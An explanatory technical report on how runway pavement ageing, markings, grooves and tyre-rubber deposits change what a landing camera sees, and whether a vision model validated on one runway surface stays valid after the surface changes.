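# How runway surfaces change in appearance, and whether a validated vision model stays valid

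## Runways, their markings and the cameras that read them

Vision-based landing guides an aircraft down to a runway using an on-board camera and software that finds the runway in the picture. Most current designs use neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on example images rather than from rules written by an engineer. The approach is attractive because a camera needs no radio equipment at the airport and keeps working when somebody jams the satellite signal. But the camera needs a visible runway surface, and that surface changes. Over months and years, asphalt turns grey, tyres leave rubber on it and paint wears away. Maintenance crews then scrub, repaint or replace the surface, sometimes overnight.

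Krohn and Bullock's *Time-Lapse Photography of Runway Reconstruction For Education and Training* uses fixed cameras to follow one runway replacement from start to finish at Porter County Regional Airport in Indiana, in pictures spanning nine weeks. The first picture, from 29 April 2016, shows the original pavement. A week later, a milling machine was grinding off the old asphalt. Crews then treated the soil underneath, so this was a full reconstruction and not just a new top layer. They laid asphalt from 25 May until late June and painted the markings on 30 June and 1 July.

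Suppose an engineer had tested a landing model on hundreds of images of that runway in April and found it accurate enough. In July the aircraft flies the same approach with the same camera, but the pavement, its colour and every painted line are new. Whether the April result still counts depends on which parts of the surface the software uses, and at what distance, so this section first describes the markings and the cameras. In this report, a runway's surface condition means its pavement, grooves, rubber, markings and repairs on a given date.

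### The markings and where they lie

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, gives the position and size of every line on a runway in its *Standards for Airport Markings* (2020). The document is formally a recommendation, but airports must follow it on projects that use federal grant money. The usual sequence of markings described in *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2025), a public collection of approach images from many countries, is much the same. The dimensions below are for a precision runway about 45 m (150 feet) wide, and all six markings are white.

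| Marking | Where it lies | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold stripes | From 6 m beyond the threshold, side by side across the runway | 12 stripes, each 45.7 m long and 1.75 m wide |
| Designation number | Just beyond the threshold stripes | Most characters 18.3 m tall |
| Centreline | Along the middle, between the numbers at the two ends | Dashes 36.5 m long and at least 0.9 m wide, with 24.3 m gaps |
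| Aiming point | From 311 m beyond the threshold, one block on each side of the centreline | Two blocks, each 45.7 m by 9.1 m |
| Touchdown zone markings | In pairs of groups at 152 m intervals, over roughly the first 900 m | Bars 22.9 m by 1.8 m, in groups of three, two or one |
| Edge markings | Along both sides of the usable width | Continuous stripes at least 0.9 m wide |

The threshold is the start of the part of a runway where aircraft may land. Some image collections call the threshold stripes the "piano" because they look like piano keys. The touchdown zone is the first part of the runway beyond the threshold, where the wheels should meet the ground. The designation number is the runway's magnetic heading divided by ten and rounded, so a heading of 183 degrees gives 18. Parallel runways add a letter for left, centre or right.

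The FAA requires the number and the centreline on all paved runways, but it requires all six markings only on precision runways, those with an approach procedure usable in less than three-quarters of a mile of visibility. A camera system that depends on threshold stripes will therefore not work at some small airfields.

The threshold, where the landing part of a runway begins, is not always at the start of the asphalt. A displaced threshold lies some way down the pavement and is marked by a white bar, about 3 m deep, painted across it. Only paint marks where that runway starts for a landing aircraft, which matters for any software that looks for the runway's corners.

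### From a picture to a position

Airbus worked on the problem with a test airliner in a project called Autonomous Taxi, Takeoff and Landing. Airbus' *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing* explains that the company chose a convolutional neural network, which builds up visual features layer by layer from its training images, because detectors made of hand-written rules were too brittle outside controlled surroundings. This choice has a drawback for anyone who maintains a runway. Although an engineer can see what a hand-written detector responds to by reading its rules, nobody can tell from a trained network's design alone whether its output depends on the stripes, the dark strip of asphalt or the grass alongside.

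Most published systems split the work into stages. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, the successor to the LARD collection with about 110,000 images from virtual globes and flight simulators, use a three-stage design that they trace to the Swiss company Daedalean:

1. An object detector, which is a neural network, draws a box around the runway in the full image.
2. The software cuts out the box, and a second stage finds the key features inside it, typically the four corners of the runway and some of its outlines.
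3. A geometric calculation, which need not involve machine learning, turns those points and lines into a pose estimate: the position of the aircraft relative to the runway (three numbers) and its orientation (three angles).

The last stage works because the corners of a flat rectangle of known size appear at a different set of pixels from each viewpoint. The software can therefore calculate the viewpoint using the corner pixels, the runway's real dimensions and the properties of the lens.

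Daedalean flew such a system in Florida in March 2021, on two flights with eighteen approaches. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which conventional software smooths the pose over time, then computes how far the aircraft is from its intended glide path, sideways and vertically, much as a radio landing system would. The design covers hard-surface runways in daylight and good visibility. A separate component checks each input for signs that it lies outside the conditions the system's performance guarantees cover.

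Errors matter more at some stages than at others. A box that is slightly too large is harmless as long as it contains the runway, but a misplaced corner causes an error in the computed pose. Ducoffe and colleagues knew this but still chose to label runways by their corners, because a person can mark corners on any image, even a frame from a landing video whose camera is unknown. They accepted that corners become unstable when something hides part of the runway, and that the computed position is sensitive to small errors in them. Daedalean's engineers had reduced this sensitivity, but not eliminated it, by including facts about the runway, such as its width, in the calculation.

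The recorded positions of a runway's corners can depend a good deal on its painted markings. To correct the runway coordinates for LARD 2.0, Bougacha and colleagues labelled the threshold stripes by hand in 500 overhead images, trained a detector on them, and located each runway's end corners from the block of stripes it detected.

### Following a centreline on the ground

The problem is simpler after touchdown. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical aircraft with cameras on the nose and both wings. A network uses the camera images to estimate the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and its heading relative to that line. The autopilot then steers the nose back to the middle of the runway as the aircraft slows. Paul and colleagues focus on the safety argument, and for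 that purpose they assume the system belongs to design assurance level A, the level for functions whose failure could be catastrophic.

Taxiing along a taxiway is the same task with a different line. The task has two unknowns instead of six, the camera height barely varies, and the line is close. But such a system may have only one marking to go by, and on a runway that marking is a row of dashes with 24 m of bare pavement between them. If a dash has faded or rubber covers it, the system has no set of corners to use instead.

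### Brightness, conditions and tests

A camera records the light that surfaces send back. Reflectance is the share of incoming light that a surface reflects, and it can depend on the wavelength and the direction of view. Contrast is the difference in brightness between a marking (or the whole runway) and what lies beside it, divided by the brightness of that background. If paint reflects six times as much light as the asphalt around it, its contrast is (6 − 1)/1 = 5. If the asphalt then pales until it reflects twice as much light as before, while the paint stays the same, the contrast falls to (6 − 2)/2 = 2.

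An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions under which a system is designed to work. Validation means showing by test that a model meets its required performance under stated conditions. Machine-learning engineers also use the word for the weaker checks they run while still adjusting a model. Distribution shift is a difference between the images engineers used to develop and test a model and those it receives in use. It can occur when the model is used at a new airport, or when paving work changes a runway at the original one.

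The operational design domain of LARD 2.0 covers aircraft between 6,000 m and 280 m before the threshold, within 3 degrees either side of the centreline and on descent angles from 1.8 to 5.2 degrees, in good weather, at runways with threshold stripes. The stripes are the only requirement related to surface condition, so a runway that has them would qualify both before and after a complete rebuild, however different the two surfaces looked. Bougacha and colleagues also discarded images in which faults in the virtual globes had left the markings heavily degraded or missing. This was sensible, but it may have made worn paint rarer in the dataset than on real runways.

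### What fits into a pixel

How much of the surface can a camera resolve at each distance? The LARD 2.0 images are 1,024 pixels wide and cover a field of view of 60 degrees. For a simple lens that gives a focal length, in pixels, of

$$f = \frac{1024/2}{\tan 30^\circ} \approx 887.$$

An object of width $W$ at distance $D$, seen square on, then spans $fW/D$ pixels. Lengths along the runway span far fewer pixels because the camera views the pavement at a grazing angle. At 3 degrees, a metre of length spans about a nineteenth as many pixels as a metre of width (the sine of 3 degrees is 0.052). The viewing angle at the threshold steepens near the end of the approach because the glide path in LARD 2.0 aims at a point 305 m beyond the threshold. From 280 m out, a camera on a 3 degree path is about 31 m up and views the threshold at about 6 degrees.

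| Feature | Pixels at 6,000 m | At 1,000 m | At 280 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway width, 45 m | 7 | 40 | 142 |
| Width of a threshold stripe or touchdown bar, 1.8 m | 0.3 | 1.6 | 5.7 |
| Width of the centreline, 0.9 m | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| Length of a threshold stripe, 45.7 m, on a 3 degree approach | 0.4 | 2.6 | 13 |
| Width of a groove, 6 mm, before foreshortening | under 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.02 |

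At a range of 6,000 m, a runway 3,000 m long appears about 7 pixels wide at the near end, 4 at the far end and 16 high, or roughly 90 pixels in an image of more than a million. No marking has a recognisable shape at this range. The detector sees a small patch of one tone against a background of another, so detection depends mostly on the overall reflectance of the pavement and of the ground beside it.

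Each threshold stripe first occupies a full pixel at about 1,550 m. From farther away, the stripes and the gaps between them, which cover equal areas, merge into a block with a brightness about halfway between paint and pavement. Beyond roughly 2,300 m, even that block is less than a pixel high. Paint narrower than a pixel still contributes light to it, but the paint's contrast shrinks in proportion to the share of the pixel it covers. By 280 m, each stripe measures nearly 6 pixels by 13, and a missing or half-worn one would be easy to see in the image. A groove remains far smaller than a pixel throughout the approach, so it can affect the image only by changing the average brightness of the pavement around it.

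By the same arithmetic, if the width of the runway were the only clue to distance, a one-pixel error in the second stage would make the distance estimate wrong by about 900 m at 6,000 m, 25 m at 1,000 m and 2 m at 280 m. Real systems combine several clues and average over many frames, so they should do better, but their error also grows with distance.

Large areas of tone therefore matter when the aircraft is far from the runway, and markings matter when it is close. The exact distances apply only to this camera. One with twice as many pixels across the same field of view would resolve the stripes from twice as far away. The calculation also establishes only what a network could use. Only an experiment can show whether a given network uses the stripes once they are sharp.

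### Two distinctions

Gradual changes in surface condition, such as fading and rubber build-up, take months or years. The FAA in effect allows for the gradual lightening of asphalt by counting asphalt more than two years old as a light-coloured pavement, on which the main runway markings need black borders to stay conspicuous. It also warns that the colour does not change at the same rate everywhere. Step changes happen within hours or days and result from maintenance, such as repainting, rubber removal or resurfacing.

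Large projects usually involve several step changes. Airport Improvement (2026) reports that crews at Redding in California milled the whole 7,003-foot runway and added an overlay, a new layer of asphalt on top of the existing pavement, in just under a month. The runway reopened in late October 2025, but the final striping was still unfinished the following spring. Work at Martin State Airport in Maryland ran from April to October 2024, according to Airport Improvement (2025). The runway closed fully for 21 days and otherwise only at night, so on many mornings pilots presumably landed on a runway that was partly old and partly new. The airport knows the date of a step change in advance, which helps a tester, whereas somebody has to decide when a gradual change has gone far enough to matter.

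The other distinction is between a change in appearance and a change in geometry. Repainting a faded stripe in exactly its old place alters only the appearance. The Martin State project altered both, since the contractor laid fresh asphalt, cut grooves in it, rebuilt the slopes and narrowed the runway. Narrowing can make a landing system misjudge distance even when its networks work perfectly. For example, a runway narrowed from 45 m to 30 m spans 27 pixels from 1,000 m away. Even if the second stage measures that span without error, a calculation that still uses the stored width of 45 m puts the aircraft 1,500 m away. The fix is to correct the width in the database, which retraining on pictures of the new asphalt would not do.

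Repainting can affect the accuracy of a runway's recorded position as well as its appearance. Bougacha and colleagues started from a public database of runway corners whose errors were usually a few metres, and found that the errors could be larger where maintenance had renewed the markings. An error of a few metres at one corner was already enough to make a label unusable for them. Magnetic drift can also make repainting necessary. Airport Improvement explains that Redding's runway became 17-35 because the magnetic field had drifted over the years, so the airport had to paint new numbers even though the runway's heading over the ground had not changed.

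## Asphalt, concrete and grooves

A runway's brightness changes over time even if nobody works on it. Asphalt starts nearly black and lightens, while concrete starts pale and darkens. After 10 to 15 years, the two can be hard to tell apart by brightness.

### Why asphalt lightens and concrete darkens

Asphalt pavement is crushed stone glued together with bitumen, a black residue of crude oil. On a fresh surface the bitumen coats all the stone, so a camera records only the bitumen's colour. Herold and Roberts (2005), in *Spectral characteristics of asphalt road aging and deterioration*, studied how this changes on roads around Goleta, California. They used a hand-held instrument that measures reflectance at each wavelength from 350 to 2,400 nm, from the edge of the ultraviolet, through visible light, and well into the infrared.

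Herold and Roberts attribute the change in asphalt to two processes. The bitumen ages, losing its oils fairly quickly and reacting with oxygen and sunlight for years. It also wears away and leaves bare stone. Old roads reflected more light at every wavelength, and the increase was largest in the infrared, where it exceeded 10 percentage points. The colour also shifts, because iron oxides in the stone absorb light at particular wavelengths, two of which (520 and 670 nm) are visible. The change is faster early on, with about as much difference between roads one and three years old as between three-year-old roads and roads of ten years or more.

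Unlike asphalt, concrete starts out pale, because its surface is mostly hardened cement paste, which hides the stone below. Levinson and Akbari (2001), in *Effects of Composition and Exposure on the Solar Reflectance of Portland Cement*, cast 32 concrete mixes and measured them over 69 weeks. Most grew lighter for the first six weeks as the cement hardened, and unexposed pieces then barely changed. They left some pieces out in the weather, rubbed others with motor oil and sand, and sawed others open to imitate extreme wear.

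The eight mixes with a smooth finish had an average reflectance of 0.59 before treatment. Weathering lowered it by 0.06, oil and sand by 0.05, and sawing by 0.19. Half of these mixes contained white cement, so 0.59 is higher than expected of an ordinary runway, and the changes are more useful than the starting level. The soiling test did not include tyre rubber, so it poorly represents a touchdown zone.

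### Measured reflectance

Field studies usually report albedo, the fraction of sunlight a surface reflects, counting all directions and the whole solar spectrum. For *Quantifying Pavement Albedo* (2019), researchers from the National Center for Asphalt Technology (NCAT) and Iowa State University measured roads of many ages at seven places in the central and eastern United States. They divided the reading from a sensor facing the road, half a metre above it, by the reading from a sensor facing the sky. According to the report, the test method allows readings only in summer, between 9 a.m. and 3 p.m.

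New asphalt had an albedo of about 0.07 to 0.14 and new concrete about 0.3 to 0.4. For pavement more than 15 years old, the median was 0.15 for asphalt and 0.18 for concrete, although the team found few asphalt roads that old. The California transport department, Caltrans, lists similar values. Its range for asphalt rises from 0.05 to 0.10 when new to 0.10 to 0.15 when weathered, while its range for ordinary grey concrete falls from 0.35 to 0.40 when new to 0.20 to 0.30 when weathered.

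Individual roads vary so much that the order can reverse. One twelve-year-old asphalt road in Iowa had an albedo of 0.20, while a nineteen-year-old concrete road in Texas had only 0.13. For asphalt, the main reason is the colour of the local stone. The researchers fitted a curve to the asphalt at each place:

$$\rho(t) = a \ln t + b,$$

where $\rho$ is the albedo and $t$ is the age in years. In Iowa, where the stone is pale, $a$ was 0.038 and $b$ was 0.101. In Mississippi, where it is dark, they were 0.014 and 0.088. The two curves start close together, at about 0.10 and 0.09 after one year, but reach 0.19 and 0.12 after ten. A logarithm rises as much from year 1 to year 3 as from year 3 to year 9, which agrees well with what Herold and Roberts saw in California.

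The team left asphalt in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, out of the general model because it darkened slightly with age. They found no reliable formula for concrete and concluded that they had missed at least one of its important properties. Northern roads tended to be lighter than southern ones, perhaps because snowploughs scrape them clean each winter. A national average could be wrong even about whether a particular runway is getting lighter or darker, so an engineer who wants to know how fast that runway is changing should measure it.

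### From roads to runways

Runway asphalt ages in the same sun and air as road asphalt, but aircraft wheels keep mostly to the middle of a runway and rarely touch its edges. NCAT rated wear by wheels among the strongest causes of lightening, yet found no consistent difference in colour between the wheel paths and the centre of the lane on the roads it studied, most of which carried light or moderate traffic. The lack of a consistent difference suggests that quiet parts of a runway also lighten, though it does not show how fast.

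There is also direct evidence that runways go through the same stages. The FAA's *Measurement, Construction, and Maintenance of Skid Resistant Airport Pavement Surfaces* (1986), since replaced by later editions, gave runway inspectors a code for each kind of asphalt surface. The codes range from new black surfaces, where binder covers the stone, through stone-coloured surfaces, to worn surfaces where coarse stone sticks out or has broken away.

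A larger problem is that an albedo sensor and a landing camera measure different things. Albedo includes infrared light, where asphalt brightens most, so a camera that records only visible light should register less brightening than an albedo sensor does. The camera also views the pavement at about 3 degrees, whereas the sensor gathers light reflected at all angles. *Measurement of Pavement Solar Reflectivity and Effect on Thermal Performance* reports higher albedo in the early morning and late afternoon than at midday, so the sun's angle matters even when the surface has not changed. The effect is probably stronger for a camera looking almost level towards a low sun, but albedo readings cannot confirm that. The road data are good evidence for the direction and rough size of the change with age, but weaker evidence for the pixel values in an approach image.

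### What ageing does to contrast

In symbols, the contrast of an object of luminance $L_o$ (its brightness as seen by a camera) against a background of luminance $L_b$ is

$$C = \frac{L_o - L_b}{L_b} = \frac{\rho_o - \rho_b}{\rho_b}.$$

The second form holds for matte surfaces under the same light, because the brightness of the light then cancels out. A positive value means the object is lighter than its background.

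The table applies this to the NCAT values, using the approximate middle of the range for new pavement and the median for pavement over 15 years old. The other reflectances are assumed round numbers: 0.60 for white paint in good condition, 0.10 for green grass in visible light and 0.25 for dry soil.

| Pavement | Reflectance | White marking on it | Runway against grass | Runway against dry soil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
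| New asphalt | 0.10 | 5.0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Old asphalt | 0.15 | 3.0 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| New concrete | 0.35 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Old concrete | 0.18 | 2.3 | 0.8 | −0.3 |

If the paint stays the same, markings become harder to see on asphalt and easier to see on concrete as the surface ages. New concrete, which an airport would reasonably regard as in perfect condition, has the lowest marking contrast in the table, about a seventh of that on new asphalt.

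An asphalt runway as a whole can also change from darker to lighter than the grass beside it. On the NCAT curves, asphalt passes a reflectance of 0.10, roughly that of grass, after about one year with Iowa's pale stone and about two and a half years with Mississippi's dark stone. This matters most at long range, where markings are too small to resolve. A colour camera could still separate grey from green, but a network that had learned to detect a dark strip could no longer rely on brightness, and a few years later the strip would be lighter than the grass.

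Concrete can change from lighter than dry soil to darker as it ages. Mississippi's concrete would fall below the soil's value of 0.25 after about six years, while Iowa's would stay lighter than the soil throughout its likely service life. Asphalt remains darker than dry soil throughout.

These dates depend heavily on the assumed surroundings. Grass goes pale in a dry summer and soil darkens in rain, so the pavement could switch between looking lighter and darker than its surroundings several times a year, even if the pavement itself doesn't change. The dates also depend on the wavelength the camera records. Green leaves reflect much more near-infrared than visible light, so most asphalt, whatever its age, would look darker than grass in a near-infrared image.

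### Black borders

Airports have long had to make white markings visible to pilots on pale pavement. The FAA requires black borders around markings on light-coloured pavement, and this requirement also covers asphalt more than two years old. According to the NCAT curves, asphalt of that age still reflects only about 10 to 13% of light, roughly a third as much as new concrete, so the rule requires borders well before most people would call the asphalt pale.

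A black border with a reflectance of 0.05 raises the contrast at the edge of a white marking to (0.60 − 0.05)/0.05 = 11, whatever pavement surrounds it. This holds only when the camera is close enough to resolve the border. In the LARD 2.0 images, a border 15 cm wide spans about half a pixel at 280 m.

Farther away, the border can do harm. Take a centreline 0.9 m wide on new concrete. With a 15 cm border on each side it forms a strip 1.2 m wide, which fills about one pixel at 1,000 m. The average reflectance of the strip is

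$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.60 + 0.3 \times 0.05}{1.2} \approx 0.46,$$

which gives a contrast of about 0.3 with the concrete. Without the borders, bare concrete would fill the outer 30 cm and the contrast would be about 0.5. So from 1,000 m this camera would see the line less clearly because of the borders that make it stand out at close range. On old asphalt the loss is small, from about 2.3 to 2.1.

Because of the two-year rule, an engineer may collect test images of a new asphalt runway whose markings have no borders, and the airport may add borders the first time it repaints. The markings would then have the same positions and sizes but a different outline.

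### Grooves

Many runways have grooves to drain rainwater. If a tyre hydroplanes, or rides up on a film of water, the aircraft loses braking and directional control.

The usual American groove runs across the runway and is 6 mm wide and 6 mm deep. Grooves are spaced 38 mm apart, centre to centre, so they take up about a sixth of the surface. Crews normally cut them with saws after the pavement has cured. Asphalt takes about a month to cure, and grooves cut sooner can close up under traffic. On concrete, crews can instead press the grooves into the surface before it sets. A new asphalt runway may therefore open without grooves and receive them weeks later, so its appearance changes abruptly for a second time soon after paving.

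Grooves too narrow for the camera to resolve can still change the average brightness of the pavement, because an aircraft on approach views them at about 3 degrees. At that angle, the camera captures only the top third of a millimetre of each groove's far wall, and none of its floor. These vertical surfaces, all facing the aircraft, make up about a sixth of the pavement in the image.

How bright those walls are depends on where the sun is. With the sun 30 degrees high and directly behind the aircraft, a vertical wall receives 1.7 times as much direct sunlight as flat pavement (the ratio of cos 30° to sin 30°). The average brightness is then

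$$\frac{5}{6} + \frac{1}{6} \times 1.73 \approx 1.12$$

times that of smooth pavement. With the sun directly ahead, the walls are in shadow and the figure falls to about 0.83. Two aircraft landing from opposite ends at the same moment could therefore record brightness values that differ by about a third. For comparison, the asphalt in the table brightens by a half over more than 15 years. With the sun 60 degrees high, the difference shrinks to about a tenth.

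This is a calculation, not a measurement, and it assumes matte pavement with sharp-edged grooves in direct sunlight. Light from the sky would weaken the effect by brightening the shaded groove walls, and worn edges or rubber-filled grooves would weaken it further. A tester could easily check the calculation by photographing the same runway from both ends on a sunny morning.

The darkening of wet pavement, by contrast, has been measured. When Levinson and Akbari wetted their weathered samples, the average reflectance of the smooth mixes fell by 0.23, much more than weathering or soiling had changed it. One grey-cement mix fell from 0.34 to 0.14, about the level of old asphalt. Rain can therefore make a concrete runway look like an asphalt one within minutes, and the surface may still be wet after the sky has cleared and the weather is back within a system's operating limits.

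The effect of grooves on wet pavement is less certain. The flat parts should dry sooner while water remains in the grooves, leaving fine dark lines that would blend into a slightly darker average. At a grazing angle, standing water also reflects the sky like a mirror, so a flooded patch may look bright from one direction and dark from another, which albedo readings do not capture.

### Detectors that assumed one material

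Many engineers who wrote runway detectors by hand assumed that a runway is a strip of uniform brightness. Jackson, Nelson and colleagues review several such methods for satellite images in *Runway Detection in High Resolution Remote Sensing Data*. A 2002 method looked for long, even rectangles that were brighter than their surroundings. Another used a brightness threshold to separate the image into light and dark areas, then searched for straight lines. Judging by the table above, a search for bright rectangles should work for new concrete and fail for asphalt on dry soil.

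Jackson and colleagues found this kind of variety in their images. Some runways were brighter than the surrounding ground and some were darker. Others changed brightness along their length, where builders had used different materials or had renewed or extended part of the runway.

One response was to use texture instead of brightness. Jackson and colleagues describe a 2013 classifier, by Aytekin and two co-authors, that cut images into tiles of 32 by 32 pixels and labelled each as runway or not runway. It learned from examples which of 137 texture measures were most useful. Texture can stay the same when brightness changes uniformly, but concrete, with its joints and brushed finish, has a different texture from asphalt, so a classifier of this kind still needs examples of both.

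Jackson and colleagues searched for the painted markings instead, which made their program less sensitive to the pavement but more sensitive to worn paint. The program detects long, thin shapes with closed outlines and reports a runway when at least eight lie along the same line. It found 24 of 26 runways in twelve satellite images of six airports. The two it missed were both in one image of Istanbul, where the threshold stripes had worn away.

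Neural networks don't need such assumptions written down, but they can learn similar ones from their training images. Ducoffe and colleagues criticise older image-processing methods for relying on expert knowledge of a particular setting and for their limited ability to generalise. But the conditions they set for their own detection task don't mention pavement material, so a model could meet a target score on a test set made up almost entirely of asphalt runways.

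### Runways of two materials

The hardest case is a runway with concrete ends and an asphalt middle. Airports build them this way because concrete stands up better to heavy aircraft that wait and turn at the ends. When both materials are new, the ends reflect about 3.5 times as much light as the middle. On dry soil, the ends are lighter than the ground and the middle is darker, so no single brightness threshold can pick out the whole runway. On grass, the ends stand out and the middle almost blends in. After about 15 years the two materials nearly match, with reflectances of 0.18 and 0.15, until an overlay turns the middle black again.

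Suppose such a runway is 3,000 m long, with 300 m of concrete at each end. From 6,000 m away on a 3 degree approach, the near end is about 2 pixels high in a LARD 2.0 image, the asphalt middle 13 and the far end 1. If the software mistook the start of the asphalt for the start of the runway, it would place the threshold 300 m too far along. The asphalt is as wide as the concrete, so it would appear at the right width for its distance, and only the length of the strip or the markings could reveal the error. From 1,000 m, the same mistake would move the near corners by about 14 pixels, and the threshold stripes would be just large enough to help reveal it. But those stripes lie on concrete, where white paint has the least contrast when the pavement is new.

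The join between the materials causes a different problem after touchdown. When an aircraft rolls from new concrete onto new asphalt, the contrast of the centreline rises from 0.7 to 5, perhaps in the gap between two dashes. The camera's automatic exposure must also adjust to a surface less than a third as bright. Tests on single-material runways would not cover this transition, even if they included both all-asphalt and all-concrete runways.

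## Rubber deposits and their removal

Every landing leaves some tyre rubber on the runway. At a busy airport the rubber builds up into a dark band over months, and a crew then removes it within a few nights, which lightens the surface again. This cycle can repeat several times between resurfacings.

### How a touchdown leaves rubber

An airliner's wheels are not turning when they touch the runway, so the tyres slide until the wheels match the aircraft's speed. Simpson (1989), in *Runway Rubber Removal*, a master's thesis that reviews earlier research, attributes rubber deposits to the heat and abrasion of this "spin-up".

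The heat is easy to estimate. If the friction is steady and the aircraft barely slows, half of the work done by friction goes into spinning the wheel and the other half heats the sliding surfaces:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2} I \left(\frac{V}{R}\right)^2,$$

where $I$ is the wheel's moment of inertia (its resistance to being spun), $V$ is the landing speed and $R$ is the tyre's radius. Rough values for a narrow-body airliner are 15 kg m², 70 m/s and 0.55 m, which give about 120 kJ per wheel. With a friction force of 20 kN, the spin-up takes about 0.17 seconds, and the aircraft travels 12 m in that time. A surface with more grip shortens the skid but doesn't reduce the heat.

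The rubber first coats the fine roughness of the stones, then fills the gaps between them. It also fills grooves, although Simpson reports that grooved runways collect less rubber than ungrooved ones with the same traffic. He adds that less rubber sticks to wet pavement, and that snow-clearing equipment scrapes some off.

### How much rubber a landing leaves

Popular figures for the rubber left by a landing differ, partly because some are per tyre and others per aircraft. SlashGear's *How Much Rubber Do Airplane Tires Leave On The Runway?* gives about 0.7 kg per tyre, or 4 kg for an Airbus A320 with six tyres. In *rubber runways cleaning*, a manager at Jetting Systems, a British maker of cleaning machines, gives up to 14 kg per landing. That is close to SlashGear's total for an Airbus A380 with 22 tyres, so the two figures may be consistent per tyre.

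Both figures look far too high, because a tyre does not have enough rubber to lose that much at each landing. A main tyre 1.2 m in diameter, with a tread 0.35 m wide and 10 mm of rubber to wear away, would have about 15 kg to lose. At 0.7 kg per landing, it would last only 22 landings. A more realistic assumption is that a tread lasts 250 landings, in which case each main tyre loses about 0.06 kg per landing and the four on an A320 lose about 0.25 kg.

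Some of that wear happens during braking and taxiing, so touchdown should leave less rubber. The estimate depends on assumed tyre dimensions and life and could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but an error of the factor of 16 needed to match SlashGear's figure for the A320 is unlikely.

### Where the rubber lies

Pilots steer towards the aiming point, about 300 m beyond the threshold, then raise the nose to soften the landing, so the wheels usually touch down a little beyond it. The spot varies, so the many short skid marks form a band several hundred metres long. *Airport Rubber Removal*, a comparison of water-blasting systems, also lists braking areas as places where rubber accumulates.

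Rubber collects along the paths of the main wheels. The FAA recommends measuring friction 3 m to the right of the centreline, and also at 6 m if wide-body aircraft use the runway. Philadelphia International Airport's *PHL's Biannual Rubber Removal Program Helps Keep Runways Safe* describes an autumn campaign that removed rubber from 258,300 square feet (24,000 m²) at two runway ends. That is about 7% of the two runways' combined area, based on the dimensions in the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Pennsylvania Airports*. If each cleaned strip was 900 m long, it was about 13 m wide, which fits the pattern of rubber collecting in the wheel paths.

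A band of that width covers the centreline completely. It should affect the aiming point and touchdown zone markings less, because their inner edges are about 11 m from the centreline on a 45 m runway. Rubber reaches them when an aircraft lands off-centre or has widely spaced wheels. The threshold stripes end about 50 m beyond the threshold, before most aircraft touch down, so they should stay fairly clean.

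The two ends of a runway can look quite different. Aircraft normally land into the wind, so the end downwind in the prevailing wind receives most of the landings and most of the rubber. In Philadelphia's campaign, crews cleaned the arrival areas of runways 27R and 27L, at the eastern ends, where aircraft land heading west. An engineer who tested a landing system only on approaches from the east would have seen those deposits up close, but not the western ends.

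Rubber may also look different from each direction. The FAA's *Measurement and Maintenance of Skid-Resistant Airport Pavement Surfaces* (2016), a draft that never came into force, recommended friction tests in both directions because rubber often makes the results differ. This may be because tyres smear more rubber onto the side of each stone that faces the arriving aircraft. A camera on approach views that side, so it might record a darker band than a camera approaching from the other end.

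### What the camera records

Suppose that tyre rubber reflects 5% of the light and that a heavy deposit covers 80% of the surface, paint and pavement alike. The average reflectance is then

$$\rho = 0.2\,\rho_0 + 0.8 \times 0.05,$$

where $\rho_0$ is the reflectance of the clean surface. The table applies this to the pavement values from the previous section, with white paint at 0.60.

| Pavement | Reflectance when clean | Reflectance under rubber | Contrast of the band with clean pavement | Contrast of a marking within the band |
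|---|---|---|---|---|
| New asphalt | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.4 | 1.7 |
| Old asphalt | 0.15 | 0.07 | −0.5 | 1.3 |
| New concrete | 0.35 | 0.11 | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| Old concrete | 0.18 | 0.08 | −0.6 | 1.1 |

The same deposit lowers reflectance by 0.24 on new concrete but by only 0.04 on new asphalt. If the camera's exposure puts clean white paint near the top of a 0 to 255 scale, and pixel values rise in proportion to brightness, the band is about 100 levels darker than clean concrete but only 17 levels darker than clean asphalt. The darkest fresh asphalt reflects about as little light as rubber, so the band would disappear there.

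Markings on new asphalt lose most of their contrast, falling from 5 to 1.7. On new concrete, contrast falls only from 0.7 to 0.5 because the rubber darkens the background as well as the paint. New concrete still has the lowest marking contrast in the table.

These figures assume matte surfaces. Where rubber has filled the pavement's texture, the surface is smoother and could shine when the camera faces a low sun. The band might then look lighter than the pavement around it.

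The band is also visible from much farther away than any single marking. In LARD 2.0 images from 6,000 m away, a band 13 m wide and 900 m long would be about 6 pixels high and 2 pixels wide, on a runway 7 pixels wide. On new concrete surrounded by dry soil, the band would be darker than the soil, while the concrete on either side of the band would be lighter than the soil. Rubber could therefore affect the initial detection of the runway as well as the later search for its corners and lines.

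### Finding lines among tyre marks

In *Runway vs. Taxiway*, Ganeriwala, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) encountered tyre marks while trying to automate the labelling of painted lines in runway images. They started with ALINA, a program that several of them had built for yellow taxiway lines and tested on 60,249 video frames. ALINA searches a trapezoid that stays in the same place throughout a video, picks out pixels in a chosen colour range, and traces them to form the line.

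For runways, Ganeriwala and colleagues changed the colour range from yellow to white and selected the search area by hand, but the results improved only a little. In some images the program labelled only part of a line. In one it found the right-hand line but not the left, and it sometimes labelled the horizon instead. They list tyre marks among the causes of interference, along with shadows and varying surface conditions. They did not count the errors due to each cause or give an overall score for runway labelling, so the study does not show how much of the trouble came from rubber.

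Based on the reflectance values above, a colour range would probably not separate paint from pavement well in a touchdown zone. White paint under a heavy deposit has a reflectance of about 0.16, almost the same as clean old asphalt and less than half that of clean new concrete. A range wide enough to include the covered paint would also include large areas of bare pavement.

The team then trained a neural network called AssistNet on an easier task, deciding whether an image shows a runway or a taxiway. They began with 250 images of each, some with worn markings and motion blur. The network kept confusing similar surface textures, so they added more varied images, cropped out most of the surroundings and raised the resolution from 150 × 150 to 400 × 225 pixels.

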